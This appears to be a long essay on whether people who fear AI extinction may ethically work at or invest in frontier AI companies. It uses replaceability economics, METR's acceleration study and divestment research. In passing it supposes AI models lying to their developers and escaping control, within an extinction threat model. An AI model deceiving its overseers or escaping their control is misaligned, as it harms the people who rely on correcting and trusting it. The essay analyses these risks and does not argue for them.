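The obvious difficulty is that we all put other people at risk. Bengio wrote that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable, but nobody could live by a rule that forbade every risk of death. Decker points out in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that drivers may run someone over, and that talking to someone can give them the flu. He concludes that imposing a risk can't be wrong in itself, and that anyone who argues about how much risk is too much is already a consequentialist.

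The second conclusion doesn't follow. A driver may go through a village at 30 miles an hour but not at 100, even to reach an appointment that matters a great deal to him. Someone who believes in rights can use numbers to decide where a right begins and still deny that a large enough benefit to the driver would entitle him to do 100.

Road crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year, or roughly one in 8,500. Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year is some 90 times the risk from traffic. But the employee whose work adds one in a million to extinction risk adds less than a hundredth as much danger for any one American as a year of traffic does.

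That is still 8,000 expected deaths worldwide, while the average American driver's share of annual road deaths is about one six-thousandth of a death. A consequentialist adds up the risks to everyone, and so judges the employee far more harshly than the driver. People who argue from rights usually consider each possible victim's complaint separately, and no single victim has a strong complaint against one employee. The argument from rights is therefore strongest against the industry as a whole, or a company's leaders, and weak against one engineer, unless the engineer shares responsibility for what the company does.

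Driving also differs from AI in more than the size of the risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that we may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving comes reasonably close to meeting this condition, since almost everyone uses roads, voters can change the speed limit, and insurers pay the victims. Frontier AI might benefit nearly everyone too, but a farmer in Bangladesh has no vote on the laws that govern a company in California, and after extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

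Decker's other reply is that people would agree to the gamble if asked. He argues that everyone alive will otherwise die and that AGI is the only plausible way to prevent it, so people would accept some risk of extinction in exchange for immortality. Perhaps many would, but a surgeon needs the patient's actual consent and can't operate merely because most people in that position would say yes.

Even someone who would risk extinction for a chance at immortality may have reason to delay AGI. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that AGI would certainly end death for everyone who survived its arrival. If it came a year later, about 0.75% of the people now living would die before they could benefit. But if the delay lowered extinction risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, more people alive today would, on average, become immortal. Someone who puts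 the risk at 10% could easily think that a year of careful work would lower it by that much. Most people who want to slow down are asking for a delay, whereas Decker treats the choice as one between AGI and no AGI.

A safety researcher can accept the argument from rights and still go to work, as Carlsmith does. A capabilities researcher who thinks their work adds to the danger, and does it for the pay, would find the argument much harder to answer.

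### George the chemist

In 1973, the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a man with a choice much like that of someone who fears AI but could profit from building it. George has a new doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, he has small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to work to support them. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man also dislikes them, but he points out that the laboratory will continue its work either way. If George refuses, the job will go to a rival without such scruples, who will pursue the research with more zeal.

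A utilitarian, who holds that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams didn't think George had to take it, and he was even more troubled by how obvious a utilitarian would find the answer.

Williams used "integrity" to mean the connection between what people do and the commitments on which they have built their lives. Under utilitarianism, George is just as responsible for what the rival would do as for his own actions. His opposition to the weapons is then only one factor in the decision, and he must set it aside as soon as someone else's enthusiasm changes which choice has the best outcome. Williams concluded that this cuts people off from their own actions and is literally an attack on their integrity.

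Consequentialists answer that the people the weapons would kill have more at stake than George does. If his refusal brings the weapons sooner, strangers die so that he can keep a clean conscience. George could also see taking the job as acting on his convictions, since he opposes the weapons and the job lets him slow them down. Williams later replied to the charge of self-indulgence that a man who refuses because he hates such weapons is thinking about the weapons rather than admiring himself.

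Consequentialists can also doubt that George's plan would work. He would have to spend years doing work he hates, slowly enough to make a difference but well enough to keep his job, without coming to believe in it. A capabilities researcher would find this even harder. AI companies don't pay high salaries for half-hearted work, so anyone they keep is probably speeding up AI development about as much as the rival would.

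The comparison fits some AI jobs badly. Williams stipulates that a worse man will take the job if George refuses, but an AI researcher has to guess whether that would happen. George also needs the money, while most people Anthropic wants to hire could earn a good living elsewhere. A safety researcher is more like a chemist who takes a job at the same laboratory to stop its poisons from leaking.

Williams's argument shows at most that George may refuse, not that everyone in his position must. If a researcher has organised her life around preventing extinction and believes she can best do so at Anthropic, leaving to avoid complicity might betray her commitments.

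The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a similar choice in real life. He joined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left. The others finished the bomb without him. He spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for that work.

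Rotblat believed that a dangerous rival justified the work, and he stopped when the rival dropped out. Anthropic's rivals haven't dropped out, so someone there could admire him and still stay. But many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason and carried on after it no longer applied. Rotblat later wrote that the reason they gave most often for staying was scientific curiosity.

### What those who profit might owe

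Some critics ask for less than resignation. They think anyone making billions from machines that they believe might kill everyone should at least debate a serious opponent in public, and have to explain why they are building the technology and whether they expect it to turn out well. The opponent might be a Nobel laureate in their own field who thinks they should stop, such as Hinton.

One objection is that an argument is just as good whoever makes it. If researchers at Google DeepMind answer the critics, as some have, their chief executive doesn't need to. Company leaders and their families would also die in a catastrophe, which ought to make them careful even if they never debate their critics.

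Critics reply that people can talk themselves into a great deal when the glory comes now and the harm might come ten years later. They also think people who hold power over others should answer for it in person, because a leader who sends a deputy never has to face follow-up questions. Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, complains that Amodei changed the subject when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost at once.

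A debate would take a chief executive only an evening, so refusing one is hard to excuse. It could help people decide whether to work for the company, buy its shares or demand a law against what it is doing. But it wouldn't give anyone the right to endanger the public, so if building the technology violates people's rights, it would still violate them after a debate.

Others who profit could do something similar on a smaller scale. One proposal is that investors who fear a start-up may do more harm than good should publish their specific concerns before investing, so that engineers thinking of joining know what to watch for. Employees can publish their disagreements, as Carlsmith did, or refuse to sign agreements that would prevent this. A saver whose pension holds a few dollars' worth of Alphabet bears much less responsibility, and might reasonably feel that writing to a legislator is enough.

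## How much one worker changes the risk

Benton describes many safety researchers at AI companies as feeling trapped. They expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop, but they may contribute to enormous harm if they continue. People defend capabilities jobs with the same reasoning, arguing that the company will hire somebody anyway, so the world is no safer if a worried engineer turns the offer down.

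The best-known version of this argument comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone who would save nine, so her taking it saves one extra life a week. If she instead takes a well-paid job and gives away two thirds of her salary, she can count nearly all the good her donations do as her own impact, because whoever had that job in her place would probably have given away very little.

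He applies the same reasoning to jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Another engineer in her job would probably have caused at least as much carbon dioxide to be emitted, so her work makes nobody worse off, and her donations make some people better off. A trader who speculates on wheat is harder to defend, because she would make different trades from her replacement and so hurt different people. Extinction risk is more like carbon dioxide, since it falls on everyone no matter who does the work.

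MacAskill was defending people who give their extra earnings away. An engineer who keeps the money can use only MacAskill's point that someone else would otherwise do the job. That would show at best that taking the job does no extra harm, and only if the replacement would have done all of the same work. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the real effects can be considerably more complex.

### Where the other candidate goes

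In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes suggesting that a worker's direct effect is close to zero because workers are replaceable, and for using this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. If it does, the replacement will probably be worse at the job, which is a reason to refuse dangerous work. Even if half of some very harmful work would have happened anyway, the other half still does a lot of harm.

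Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison between a worker and one replacement because taking a job sets off a chain of replacements. If an engineer joins Anthropic, the person who would have had the job may go to OpenAI and displace someone else, who joins Google DeepMind. Anthropic has as many engineers as it would have had anyway, but the industry may have one more. Extinction risk depends on how much work the whole industry does, so replacement offsets the engineer's contribution only if the chain ends with somebody leaving frontier AI or never entering it.

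Economists have a standard way to estimate how often that happens. The elasticity of labour supply, $\varepsilon_s$, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of labour demand, $\varepsilon_d$, is the percentage by which the number of jobs on offer rises when pay falls by 1%. One new entrant pushes pay down very slightly. Some existing workers then leave for other industries, and companies create some extra jobs. In a simple competitive market, the expected number of extra jobs is

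$$\frac{\varepsilon_d}{\varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_d}$$

which always lies between zero and one. If the two elasticities are equal, each entrant adds half a job. Entrants add less than half where workers can easily move elsewhere, as in banking, and more where they badly want to stay, as in charities. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* gives these examples and adds two extremes. Where a regulator fixes the number of places, as with medical training in Britain, one more applicant adds almost nothing. Where an employer can't find enough people who meet its standards, one more adds close to a whole job.

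One new engineer usually has no effect on how many people companies hire. But if a thousand new engineers would lead companies to create 500 jobs, each engineer adds half a job on average. Most add none, and a few lead a company to hire several more people.

People disagree about how far the second extreme applies to AI. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn points out that some firms hire every applicant who is good enough, so hiring one person doesn't lead them to turn another away. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replies that such a firm still has to decide how good is good enough, and will slowly raise its standard as more people apply. Todd, who also co-founded 80,000 Hours, suggests there that each person who enters an ordinary job market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs.

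### A formula for one worker

These effects fit into a short formula for the change in extinction risk when someone takes a job:

$$\Delta R = (1-r) \times a - s - d$$

Here $a$ is the risk that the job's work adds, and $r$ is the share of that work the industry would have done anyway. The worker may also lower the risk, by $s$ through safety efforts beyond what a replacement would have made, and by $d$ through donations they would not otherwise have given. Influence on the company's decisions is counted in $s$.

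Take a capabilities researcher whose work adds 2 in a million to the risk. Their safety efforts remove 0.1 in a million and their donations remove 0.2. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers are only an illustration. If the industry would have done 80% of the work anyway,

$$\Delta R = 0.2 \times 2 - 0.1 - 0.2 = +0.1$$

and if it would have done 90%,

$$\Delta R = 0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$$

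The first result means 800 expected deaths, and the second means 800 lives saved. Two colleagues could agree about how dangerous AI is, how much their work speeds it up and what their donations achieve, but still reach opposite conclusions about the job because one thinks the labour market is slightly more crowded.

If a replacement would be equally good, $r$ is just the share of an entrant's work that displaces someone else's, which is $\varepsilon_s / (\varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_d)$. The elasticities therefore decide the verdict:

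| Supply elasticity compared with demand | Share done anyway ($r$) | Change in risk, per million |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.2 | +1.3 |
| Equal | 0.5 | +0.7 |
| 4 times | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 5.7 times | 0.85 | 0 |
| 9 times | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Todd's range of 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs corresponds to the first three rows, and in all three the job makes extinction more likely.

A difference in skill makes the job even harder to defend. Suppose the next candidate would do 90% as much as the researcher. To reach the break-even point, the researcher would have to displace someone from the industry about 94% of the time, because $0.94 \times 0.9 \approx 0.85$.

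Generous donors can avoid much of this uncertainty. If $10 billion of safety spending lowers the risk by one percentage point, a researcher who gave $2 million would lower it by 2 in a million, enough to offset all the risk their work adds even if nobody would have replaced them. If the spending is a tenth as effective, the same gift lowers the risk by only 0.2 in a million, and whether that is enough again depends on how replaceable the researcher is.

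### How scarce AI researchers are

Frontier AI companies behave as though good people are very hard to replace. Anthropic spends more than $100,000 per employee per month, according to Hale (2026), *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Money alone often isn't enough. To court a candidate who had trained as a classical violinist, Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, bought them an unusual stringed instrument, according to IT之家 (2026), *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了*. Cursor's head of recruiting said only 50 people in the world could do such jobs well.

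The pool is small in China too. A recruiter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* thinks only about 200 people there could lead the training of a large model. If higher pay can't produce more such people, labour supply is inelastic and $r$ is low. Employers probably can't fully replace someone with these skills who stays out of frontier AI.

Recruiters have an interest in describing talent as scarce, but companies' hiring also suggests that it is. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, reports that Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150% in a year. A company growing that fast doesn't have a fixed number of positions to fill. 80,000 Hours takes high salaries and fast hiring as signs that a shortage of talent holds these companies back, and adds that a job offer is some evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate.

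Very high pay doesn't prove that a worker has an equally large effect on AI progress. Companies may bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person, in which case part of a huge salary pays for keeping that person away from a competitor. If a researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, one company gains much of what the other loses, and dangerous AI may arrive about when it would have anyway.

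Many hires are moves of this kind. In a year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785. Nearly 70 specialists left the team that builds ByteDance's main models, and about 30 of them went to its rival Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). These figures cover people who already had jobs, but they suggest that a skilled researcher who misses out on one job in the industry will often find another. If so, someone who joins the industry usually adds to its total workforce.

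Refusing a job could also help methods spread between companies. If a worried researcher turns Anthropic down, Anthropic may poach someone from OpenAI instead. That slows OpenAI, but the new hire brings what 华尔街见闻 calls "recipes", the knowledge of which data, model sizes and training methods work. Some candidates reportedly give this away in job interviews. However, an outsider who joins also frees someone else to move, so it is hard to say whether refusing or accepting spreads methods more.

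Not everyone in the industry is hard to replace. A junior software engineer competes with many similar applicants and probably adds little to the risk. Suppose the engineer's work adds 0.2 in a million to the risk, and the industry would have done 80% of that work anyway. The engineer is then responsible for 0.04 in a million, which quite a small donation could outweigh. A star whose work adds 20 in a million, only 30% of which would have happened anyway, is responsible for 14 in a million. If reducing the risk by one percentage point costs $10 billion, the star would have to give about $14 million to make up for it. The people who can contribute the most are often the hardest to replace, so the argument that someone else would do the work is often weakest for them.

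Workers can learn something about their own case by asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, as 80,000 Hours suggests. If the manager says the team would wait until next year, $r$ is probably low. It is probably higher if the manager has three equally good finalists, at least for that company.

### How much one person speeds things up

The other large unknown is $a$, the risk the work adds. For most capabilities jobs, that risk comes mainly from bringing dangerous AI sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. If each year of delay would lower extinction risk by one percentage point, each day would lower it by about 27 in a million. A worker who adds 2 in a million would then be bringing dangerous AI forward by a little under two hours.

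Recent evidence makes two hours a reasonable guess for one researcher. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, the organisation Benton joined, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

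The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the result unsurprising and thinks METR has a stronger case than it was free to publish.

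If overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but had no part in the study. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms, so a doubling overall requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

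$$\text{speed of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power}}$$

and speeding it up two to three times with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

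In Cotra's simple model, an extra human researcher still matters because the AI multiplies each researcher's labour, including the new one's. Having 1% more researchers means about half a percent faster progress in algorithms. At a company with 2,000 researchers that would otherwise build dangerous AI in a year, one more average researcher speeds up this progress by 0.025%. That brings the danger forward by about two hours, or somewhat less because part of the progress towards dangerous AI comes from larger training runs.

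One more worker matters less if AI starts to replace researchers instead of multiplying what they do. If AI agents did nine tenths of the labour on their own, one more human would add a tenth as much, or about 13 minutes. On that view, the risk from taking a capabilities job is falling quickly. So is the value of joining an AI company to do safety research by hand, unless people are still better than AI at choosing which safety problems to work on.

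### What a whole company can delay

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than that. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate as only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, so the later AI model can benefit from what they learn.

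If a day is worth 27 in a million, two to three days are worth between 55 and 82 in a million, about as much as 27 to 41 researchers add if each adds 2 in a million and nobody would have replaced them. A few dozen people could match a company-wide decision because the decision mostly delayed one training run, while the researchers would be adding to work that the delay did not affect.

Which part of a company someone works in may therefore matter a great deal. Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of that length delays superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay is longer than 14 days because the wait applies to each new model, and slower research at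 each step delays the next. By the same logic, an engineer who makes AI better at AI research may bring the danger forward by more than an engineer who gets a single training run ready a week early.

All these estimates of delay come from one model of how AI will develop, and forecasters disagree about how much a day's delay would lower the risk of extinction. If a year's delay lowered it by five percentage points, a researcher who brought the danger forward by two hours would add about 11 in a million to the risk. The researcher would add nothing if safety researchers would make no use of the extra time.

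### When safety work speeds up AI

Safety jobs also have an $a$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models more useful as well as easier to control. Sceptics also worry that a company could turn a test for dangerous abilities into a target for its next model, and that researchers who work out what happens inside a model may find ways to make it more efficient.

Bengio complains that safety work makes the next model easier to release, which is another way a worker could raise the risk. Anthropic delayed its training run partly to improve alignment. Suppose its safety team had finished in four weeks instead of six, and the company had started training two weeks earlier. On the AI Futures Project's estimate, the world would have lost less than a day. If the team's work made the finished model even slightly less likely to escape control, it would probably have been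 worth doing. The case for the work would be weaker if Anthropic would otherwise have waited a year.

Replaceability works differently here than it does for someone earning to give. Let $S$ be the risk that a safety job's work removes and $a$ the risk it adds by speeding up AI. A replacement would have done the same share of both, so with no donations,

$$\Delta R = (1-r) \times (a - S)$$

If $S$ is larger than $a$, taking the job helps whatever $r$ is, though it helps less when $r$ is high. A safety researcher can therefore decide whether the work is good without knowing how crowded the labour market is, although a better researcher will add more of both $S$ and $a$. A capabilities researcher who plans to donate does need to know, because if they turned the job down, someone else might do the work but probably nobody else would make the donation.

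The dispute over safety work is about $S$ and $a$, and researchers disagree about which projects have done more good than harm. 80,000 Hours notes that the answer depends on the particular research and on how widely the company shares it. Secret work that makes one company's chatbot more obedient mostly helps that company. A published method for catching an AI that lies to its developers could make every company's models safer, and does less to help any one company get ahead.

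### What the worker gives up elsewhere

The formula so far treats a person who refuses the job as someone who would do nothing else about AI. Many would do something. If $o$ is the risk they would have removed in their best alternative, the full change is

$$\Delta R = (1-r) \times a - s - d + o$$

In the favourable version of the example, where $r$ is 0.9, taking the job lowers the risk by 0.1 in a million. If the researcher could have lowered it by 0.3 in a million elsewhere, taking the job still does some good, but it leaves the risk 0.2 in a million higher than the alternative would have.

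80,000 Hours thinks there are many more good places to work outside the AI companies than there used to be, including government institutes, nonprofits and universities. METR's report shows what a few people can do at one of them. Cotra, who works at METR, calls it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She may be partial, but the report did give the public a kind of evidence that had mostly stayed inside the companies. It also needed people on the inside, because it relied on Anthropic's data and on interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees.

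Workers can be replaced in alternative jobs too. If METR had a second candidate almost as good as Benton, his $o$ is smaller than his work there would suggest. But a small organisation that needs rare skills often has no such candidate, and 80,000 Hours argues that joining one can add close to a whole job. LawZero may be in this position, since Bengio has said that it lacks people. A nonprofit that is short of money, however, may fill its one vacancy whether or not a particular person applies. That person might then do more by taking a well-paid job and funding a second post at the nonprofit.

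For many engineers, the realistic alternative is an ordinary software job, where they would do nothing about extinction risk and have less to give away. Their $o$ is close to zero, so they can use the shorter formula. A safety researcher with an offer from a good outside organisation can't use it, because to justify joining an AI company they have to show that they would do more good there than outside it.

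## How much one investor changes the risk

Most investors are easier to replace than skilled AI researchers, because a dollar from someone who fears AI buys the same chips as anyone else's. An investor's effect on the risk depends largely on whether the company gets the money at all.

When Anthropic went public, people who paid the offer price bought new shares from the company, so it received their money. Anyone who bought after trading opened paid another investor instead. The same is true of private companies. A funding round gives the company money to spend, but when an existing backer sells a stake, as Aschenbrenner tried to do in July 2026, the backer keeps the proceeds.

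### From the share price to the risk

Buying shares from another investor can still help a company, but only indirectly. The purchase adds to the risk only if it raises the share price, the higher price lowers the company's cost of capital (the return investors demand for supplying money), the company then spends more on development, and that spending brings dangerous AI closer. Selling shares works the same way in reverse.

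Nearly all of the effect disappears at the start, because another investor will take the shares for a tiny discount. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate how much the cost of capital rises when socially conscious investors shun some companies. A simple textbook version of the calculation, which treats the shunned shares and the rest of the market as equally risky, is

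$$\Delta r \approx \pi \times \frac{m}{1-m} \times q \times (1-\rho^2)$$

Here $\pi$ is the extra return that people expect from shares over safe assets, $m$ is the fraction of market wealth belonging to investors who refuse to hold certain shares, and $q$ is the fraction of the market those shares make up. The correlation $\rho$ measures how closely the shunned shares move with the others. When it is close to one, the two groups of shares are nearly interchangeable, so other investors need only a little extra expected return to swap one for the other.

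Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of US stock market wealth and shun about a quarter of all firms. They estimate that this boycott raises those firms' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. The textbook formula gives about the same answer if $\pi$ is 6% and $\rho$ is 0.93. A company raising $100 billion would have to pay investors about $4.4 million more a year, which is too little to change its plans.

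They think a boycott would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. It takes so many investors because the $m/(1-m)$ term in the formula is 0.02 when 2% of them refuse, 1 when half do, and 4 when 80% do. AI shares may be harder to replace in a portfolio than shares of the companies in this study. But even if their correlation with the rest of the market were only 0.7, a boycott by 2% of investors would raise AI companies' cost of capital by less than two basis points.

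Anthropic gives its staff equity, so a higher share price also lets it attract the same people with fewer shares. This could matter a good deal if the price doubled, but one small investor hardly affects the price.

### What happened when investors sold

Berk and van Binsbergen checked their estimate against the FTSE USA 4 Good Index, which the world's largest social index fund tracks. When companies joined or left the index because their social or environmental ratings had changed, their share prices and cost of capital barely moved.

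The campaign against apartheid is a better-known test of divestment. By the end of the 1980s, about 150 educational institutions had sold their shares in companies doing business in South Africa. NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?* reports that the economists Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan studied South Africa's financial market and the share prices of American companies operating there, found no discernible effect on the companies' valuations, and suggested that the boycott had mostly moved shares to investors who cared less about apartheid.

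Welch told an audience at the University of California, Los Angeles, that even the government sanctions of 1986, which restricted trade and lending, had no statistically significant effect on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, the student newspaper Daily Bruin (2014) reported. A graduate student who campaigned for divestment from fossil fuels replied that divestment is a political tool, not an economic one. Share prices can't show whether he was right, because a campaign might change voters' minds without costing any company money.

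Other researchers have found larger effects. Luo and Balvers (2015), in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, conclude that investors earn a substantial premium for holding "sin stocks" that socially responsible funds avoid. They argue that lawsuits, neglect by other investors and difficulty in trading the shares don't readily explain the premium. If they are right, sin-stock companies pay noticeably more for capital, which is hard to reconcile with an effect of less than half a basis point.

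*Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2024) cites nine studies, most from 2021 or later, which suggest that investors worried about the climate have already changed companies' cost of capital. The paper calls this conclusion contentious because other investors may be offsetting the effect. Even if the conclusion is right, the studies concern large numbers of investors acting together, so one person's share of the effect would still be minute.

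### How companies respond to dearer money

If a boycott did make capital more expensive, the companies might not respond as the boycotters hoped. Hartzmark and Shue used data from 2002 to 2020 to study how companies' greenhouse gas emissions changed after their financing became easier or harder. They compared the fifth of companies that emitted the most per dollar of revenue with the fifth that emitted the least, a 261-fold difference.

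A rise of one percentage point in a dirty company's cost of capital led it to emit about 6 more tons per million dollars of revenue. Financial distress added roughly 40 to 75 tons. The cleanest companies, many of them insurers and banks, emitted only about 5 tons to begin with, and their emissions barely changed. The dirty companies also polluted more after other firms in their industry had poor returns, which their own emissions could hardly have caused.

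Hartzmark and Shue explain this by the timing of profits. Cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off later, and a higher cost of capital makes later profits less attractive. They value a project that earns $C$ next year, growing at a rate $g$, as

$$PV = \frac{C}{r-g}$$

where $r$ is the cost of capital. Suppose an AI company can release a product quickly and earn $8 billion next year, growing by 2% a year, or spend longer making it reliable and earn $4 billion, growing by 6%. At a 10% cost of capital, both plans are worth $100 billion. At 11%, the quick release is worth $89 billion and the careful one $80 billion.

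This is a reason to worry about AI companies that are short of money, but training a more powerful model is also an expensive project that pays off later. Hartzmark and Shue cite a study that found that higher interest rates reduce research spending and venture capital investment. They also accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital reduces a dirty company's total emissions, even though the company pollutes more per dollar. Extinction risk probably depends more on how powerful AI becomes than on the danger per dollar of revenue, so a higher cost of capital would probably reduce that risk on balance.

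### An estimate for one investor

Suppose someone has $500,000 in American shares, a quarter of it in AI companies. The whole portfolio is about one hundred-millionth of the market. If this person refused to hold the $125,000 of AI shares, the textbook formula implies that the companies' cost of capital would rise by about two billionths of a percentage point.

Getting from there to extinction risk takes several guesses. Suppose AI companies spend $500 billion a year on development, and would cut that spending by 10% if their cost of capital rose by one percentage point. Suppose also that 1% more spending speeds up progress by half a percent, that dangerous AI is otherwise a year away, and that each year of delay would lower the risk by one percentage point.

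| What the investor does with $125,000 | Extra development spending | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Buys new shares that nobody else would have bought | $125,000 | 10 |
| Buys new shares when others would have supplied 90% of the money | $12,500 | 1 |
| Holds existing shares | About $100 | Less than 0.01 |

Each of these guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But the gap of more than a thousandfold between new money and existing shares doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, because the same danger applies to every row.

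A small investor could also offset the expected harm quite cheaply. If $10 billion of safety spending lowers the risk by one percentage point, $1,250 would offset the harm in the top row and $1 would offset the harm in the bottom one. Anyone who objects to owning a few listed AI shares therefore needs a reason other than the harm the investor causes.

### Anthropic's first funding round

Early backers can matter far more than later investors, because they may affect whether the company exists. Tallinn defends joining Anthropic's first round by arguing that venture capitalists would have supplied as much money anyway, perhaps on better terms for the founders.

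His critics reply that Anthropic's founders needed credibility with potential recruits as well as money. Many of those recruits were worried about AI, and investors who shared that worry made the company look respectable to them. If those investors and the wider AI safety community had refused to help, Anthropic might have lost much of its early support.

One critic conceded that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway, even before ChatGPT made AI fashionable. He still thought the community should have agreed not to help another such company get started. But he acknowledged that refusing would have alienated the founders, and that people worried about safety would have lost both the profits and any influence over the company.

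Tallinn is probably right about the money, but even a small chance that he is wrong matters a lot. Suppose extinction risk rises by one percentage point for each year sooner that dangerous AI arrives, and Anthropic has brought it forward by six months, adding half a point. If refusing to invest had a 1% chance of preventing this, the investment added 50 in a million to the risk, or 400,000 expected deaths. If Anthropic has instead lowered the risk by half a point, the same investment saved 400,000 lives in expectation.

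If $10 billion of safety donations lowers the risk by one percentage point, cancelling the harm in the bad case would take $50 million. That isn't much more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed in grants for 2024. At $100 billion per point, it would take $500 million. An early backer can still make a reasonable case for investing, but that case depends on whether the company does good and how much the donations achieve.

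Later investors had less effect on whether Anthropic survived. FTX, for example, bought $500 million of non-voting shares about a year after the first round. The money paid for a lot of computing power, but FTX's approval mattered less because Anthropic already had staff and backers.

### Whether money limits AI development

When Anthropic went public, its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, so anyone who turned down an allocation could expect somebody else to take it. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project usually changes little because other investors will fund it instead. They think investors do more by funding worthwhile projects that are too unprofitable to attract other money, which describes a safety nonprofit much better than it describes Anthropic.

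But AI companies still need vast amounts of capital. Calvin put Anthropic's deals for computing power at $500 billion, more than four times the $119.5 billion it raised in November. Anthropic will have to pay for them from revenue, loans or further share sales. Halperin thinks the industry's demand for capital is probably already raising interest rates. If investors as a whole demanded much higher returns from AI companies, the companies would almost certainly build less.

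The total supply of capital can therefore limit the industry, even though no ordinary investor can. But an extra billion dollars would speed up work less if that work is waiting for people, chips or safety tests.

Refusing to lend to an AI company may have more effect than selling its shares. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) cites a review which found that divestment has little lasting effect on the prices of listed shares but can affect the cost of capital in other markets. A bank that refuses to make a large loan for a data centre may force the company to accept worse terms elsewhere, especially if other banks refuse too.

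Someone who sells AI shares to buy government bonds doesn't keep all of that money out of AI. The person who sold the bonds now has cash and may invest it in the same AI companies.

### Selling or voting

A shareholder who wants a company to behave differently can sell their shares or keep them and vote. Selling usually passes the vote to someone who cares less about the problem. Broccardo and colleagues compare the two strategies in a model of polluting companies. A company can spend an amount $d$ to avoid doing harm $h$ to the public. Each investor gives other people's welfare a weight $\lambda$, from zero if they are completely selfish to one if they value others' gains as much as their own.

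An investor who owns a fraction $s$ of the company loses $s \times d$ if it cleans up. The investor therefore votes for the change when

$$\lambda \times [h - (1-s)d] > s \times d$$

The term in square brackets is the benefit to everyone else, minus what the other shareholders pay. If $s$ is tiny, the investor loses almost nothing, so even slight concern for others is enough.

They illustrate this with DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million to burn a toxic chemical safely instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. The pollution did an estimated $350 million of harm, so burning the chemical would have brought society a net benefit of $331 million. It would have cost a family that owned 20% of DuPont $3.8 million, and someone with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 about 19 cents.

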